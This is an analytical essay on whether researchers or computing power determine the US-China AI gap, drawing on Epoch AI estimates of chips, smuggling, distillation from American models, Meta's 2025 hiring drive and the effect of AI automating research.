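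Spending and pay offer two rough checks on σ. If σ is 1, compute should take the same share of the budget whether chips are plentiful or scarce. Epoch AI's figures, used in the same way as for Anthropic's 59 per cent, give 51 per cent for MiniMax and 60 per cent for Z.ai (also called Zhipu), both Chinese companies, although Anthropic spends many times more than either. Pay should follow what an extra researcher adds. With the numbers above, an extra researcher adds 6 per cent as much in China as in America if σ is 0.5, 34 per cent if it is 1 and 72 per cent if it is 2.58. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, or 29 to 57 per cent as much. Both checks favour a value near 1. But each covers only three companies, and salaries differ between China and America in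 nearly every occupation.

Between 2022 and 2025 the ratio of conference authors working in China to those working in the United States doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.2. With σ at 1 and compute unchanged, that should have shortened China's lag by about three months, but the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index stayed roughly constant. The new authors may add little at the frontier. China's compute may also have fallen further behind in the same years, and a drop of 38 per cent relative to America's would have been enough to cancel the gain in people. Epoch AI does report that the share of the world's AI compute owned by Chinese companies has declined.

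### China's chips

In spring 2025 RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would keep a large lead in total compute. The compute forecast has held up better than the one about models. In April 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* still put the American lead in models at about seven months, while DeepSeek described its new model as three to six months behind.

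In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, calculated how much heat those could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were installed. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They know of only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much computing power.

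A comparison of the largest sites could understate China's computing power if it spread its chips over many smaller ones, but production figures also show a large gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are so much weaker that their combined computing power would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The main obstacle this year is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. China makes little of it, and export controls limit how much it can buy abroad. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

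Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice the estimate.

The gap between individual labs is wider than the gap between countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a project that would be very large by Chinese standards. Each of those chips does about half the work of an H100, so the finished cluster would equal about a twentieth of OpenAI's 2025 total. DeepSeek admitted in April that it couldn't offer its best model to most customers because it lacked chips.

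Money doesn't solve this problem for China as it might for another country. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. China's six leading AI companies could not spend that much on the best chips even if they had the money. They earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI.

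Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says export controls helped produce America's lead and thinks stricter ones could extend it to years. The figures above support the first claim fairly well. The second goes beyond them because it depends on China finding no substitute for what it now smuggles, rents or copies.

### Copying from American models

Chinese labs may also stay close to the frontier by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the developer much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Distillation casts doubt on the importance of Chinese talent more directly than computing power does, because it would mean that American researchers did part of the work credited to Chinese researchers.

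There is little doubt that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's account, which Denain and Wu cite, MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. (A Council on Foreign Relations fellow attributes more than 16 million to DeepSeek, but if MiniMax took the most, that is probably the total for all three.) How much of China's progress came this way is much less certain, because some of the committees' evidence is classified and their chairmen argue for a policy of displacing Chinese models.

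Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps a lab with less compute. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 answers 71.5 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 62.1 per cent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. From these and other cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a poorer lab's compute go several times further, but not enough to close the roughly tenfold gap in compute it was considering.

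In the simple formula, a gain of that size is more than enough to explain China's seven-month lag. The formula gives that lag if copying makes Chinese compute go one and a half times as far, or a little over twice as far if China has only a seventh of America's compute. Distillation can therefore explain why Chinese labs are seven months behind when they might have been twelve. But the formula fails for larger gains, because a fivefold gain would cancel the compute gap and put China in front, and nobody can overtake a model by learning from its answers.

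Copying does not replace researchers altogether either. Models learn to reason over long tasks mainly by trial and error in simulated environments, which a lab that copies still has to build and run for itself. McGuire, who accuses DeepSeek of copying, also credits it with a real advance in how its V4 model handles very long documents at a fraction of the earlier cost. A lab that only copied would need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up more of its compute. Denain and Wu found that these runs took up 22.6 per cent of compute at MiniMax but only 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose cost they had to estimate.

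A more telling case is a Z.ai model released in 2026. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that it could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview had five months before. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so Z.ai would have had difficulty training on its answers. Z.ai may have used other American models released in between, but copying alone doesn't easily explain its model's ability. The committees take this as proof that Chinese models are no longer six months behind in hacking, although five months is only slightly less.

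### Published methods and open weights

Much knowledge moves between countries without anyone breaking a rule. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs released similar models within months. One was DeepSeek's R1, which Epoch AI estimates took about a tenth of the training compute that o1 may have needed. Knowing that something is possible helps competitors, who can stop exploring and concentrate on the approach that worked.

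Chinese companies also release the weights of many models (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can download and adapt them. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, explains this as a commercial strategy in which developers short of chips and finance give models away to win users, then sell cloud services and support. The House committees see a state plan to make other countries dependent. Both explanations can be true, since a government can encourage what companies already find profitable.

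Open weights seem to help Chinese labs keep up with one another. In April, DeepSeek's V4 was only narrowly better than rival models from Moonshot and Z.ai, a much smaller gap than the one between China and the United States. When labs build on each other's models, a researcher's work at one reaches the others quickly, so it matters less which Chinese company employs her.

Open publication can help the leading country as well as the one behind. Epoch AI points out that American labs read Chinese papers too. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, Chinese and American labs can both do twice as much with their chips. A Chinese lab with a fifth of an American lab's chips can then still do only a fifth as much. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, have brought larger gains at larger scale. American firms also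 kept citing the papers of scientists who had left the country. A talented researcher who stays in Hangzhou and publishes there therefore improves China's AI capabilities without doing much to change its position relative to America.

The leading American labs, by contrast, no longer publish much about how they train their models. Their knowledge can still reach China through distillation, gossip or researchers who change jobs. Only the last depends on migration, and it is the best remaining argument that individual moves affect the competition between countries. A researcher who has seen which of a hundred expensive experiments worked could save a lab with little computing power most of the cost of running them. Epoch AI still doubts that such spillovers can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of its release would still need about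 three months for a new training run.

### Meta's purchase of a research team

If talent matters as much as its advocates say, a rich company that is behind should be able to take the lead by hiring. Meta tried this in 2025, after its models had fallen behind. It made huge offers to individual researchers and paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, came to lead Meta's new Superintelligence Lab.

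Meta was a good place for such an experiment because it had plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists it as one of five American companies that together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and as the only one of the five that doesn't rent capacity to others. By the reasoning above, extra researchers should add more there than almost anywhere else. The pay packages also look less strange compared with spending on hardware. Fifty packages of $200 million would total $10 billion, about a sixteenth of the average $160 billion that each of the four big companies plans to spend on AI in 2026.

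Meta released little for about a year. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company made this claim in September 2026 for its Muse Spark 1.3 model. Better evidence came six weeks later, when Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). This was a strong recovery for a company that had no competitive model a year earlier.

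Meta lost ground after Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released stronger models in November. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder 44 on the new index, three points below the best Chinese model and 21 below the leader. Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers of its coding tool, may do better. At the end of the year, Meta was strongest in small models. Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task, and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) fairly claims that no model scored higher for less.

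The hiring probably worked in part. It seems to have moved Meta from well behind to within two points of the lead in about sixteen months, but Meta still isn't in first place, and its rivals kept their lead after losing people to it. Over the same period Meta also bought more chips, acquired a stake in a data supplier and stopped releasing its best models openly, and there is no way to observe how it would have done with those changes but without the recruits. Most of the recruits came from other American labs, so the episode is better evidence about the balance between companies than between countries.

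### When AI systems do the research

The formula and the headcounts assume that people do the research. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs and run a growing share of the experiments, which could make human researchers much more or much less valuable.

The argument that human researchers will become less valuable is that AI could do their work, and the amount of AI labour would depend on chips. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, so a lab's research labour is its people plus as many copies of the AI as its computers can run. Suppose an American lab has 1,000 people and enough computing power to run 100,000 copies, and a Chinese lab has 2,000 people and enough to run 20,000. The Chinese lab has twice as many people but 22 per cent as much labour. If 200 of its people move to the American lab, its labour relative to the American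 lab's falls by about 1 per cent. Without the AI copies, it would fall by a quarter. On this view, the location of researchers soon stops mattering, and a country's supply of chips determines how much research it can do. Epoch AI adds that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best systems on their own research, so their lead could grow even if the gap in computing power stays the same.

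The opposite argument is that AI can do most of the work but not all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of another. Suppose a project has ten tasks that each take a person a day. If AI does nine of them almost instantly, the person finishes a project every day instead of every ten days, and is worth up to ten times as much to the lab. A lab with twice as many such people would finish twice as many projects. The few who can do the remaining task, often said to be choosing what is worth trying, would be the scarcest input, and losing one to a rival would hurt a lab far more than it does now.

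The two arguments describe different stages of the same process. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology makes AI faster at the tasks it can already do, which makes the human tasks more of a bottleneck, and leaves fewer tasks that only humans can do. As long as some of these tasks remain, the people who do them become more valuable. When AI takes over the last one, their value to the lab collapses, possibly quickly.

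Today's evidence fits the earlier stage better. Frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would be surprising if AI were already replacing them, though most of that growth came before AI agents were much use. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR put their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but AI is clearly raising it. On research benchmarks, models generally beat humans given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems.

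AI may soon take over from people in judging which research ideas to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which evaluators rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both ideas and execution. They calculate that AI progress would begin to sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each point gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the current figure is around 9 per cent and rising.

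Testing ideas also uses chips. If a lab's compute is already busy, ten times as many proposals mean a longer queue, and researchers who can pick the few worth running become valuable. They would be worth most where compute is plentiful, which gives the best researchers another reason to work in the United States, whatever they think of the country. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so those models already take up chips that its researchers could use for experiments.
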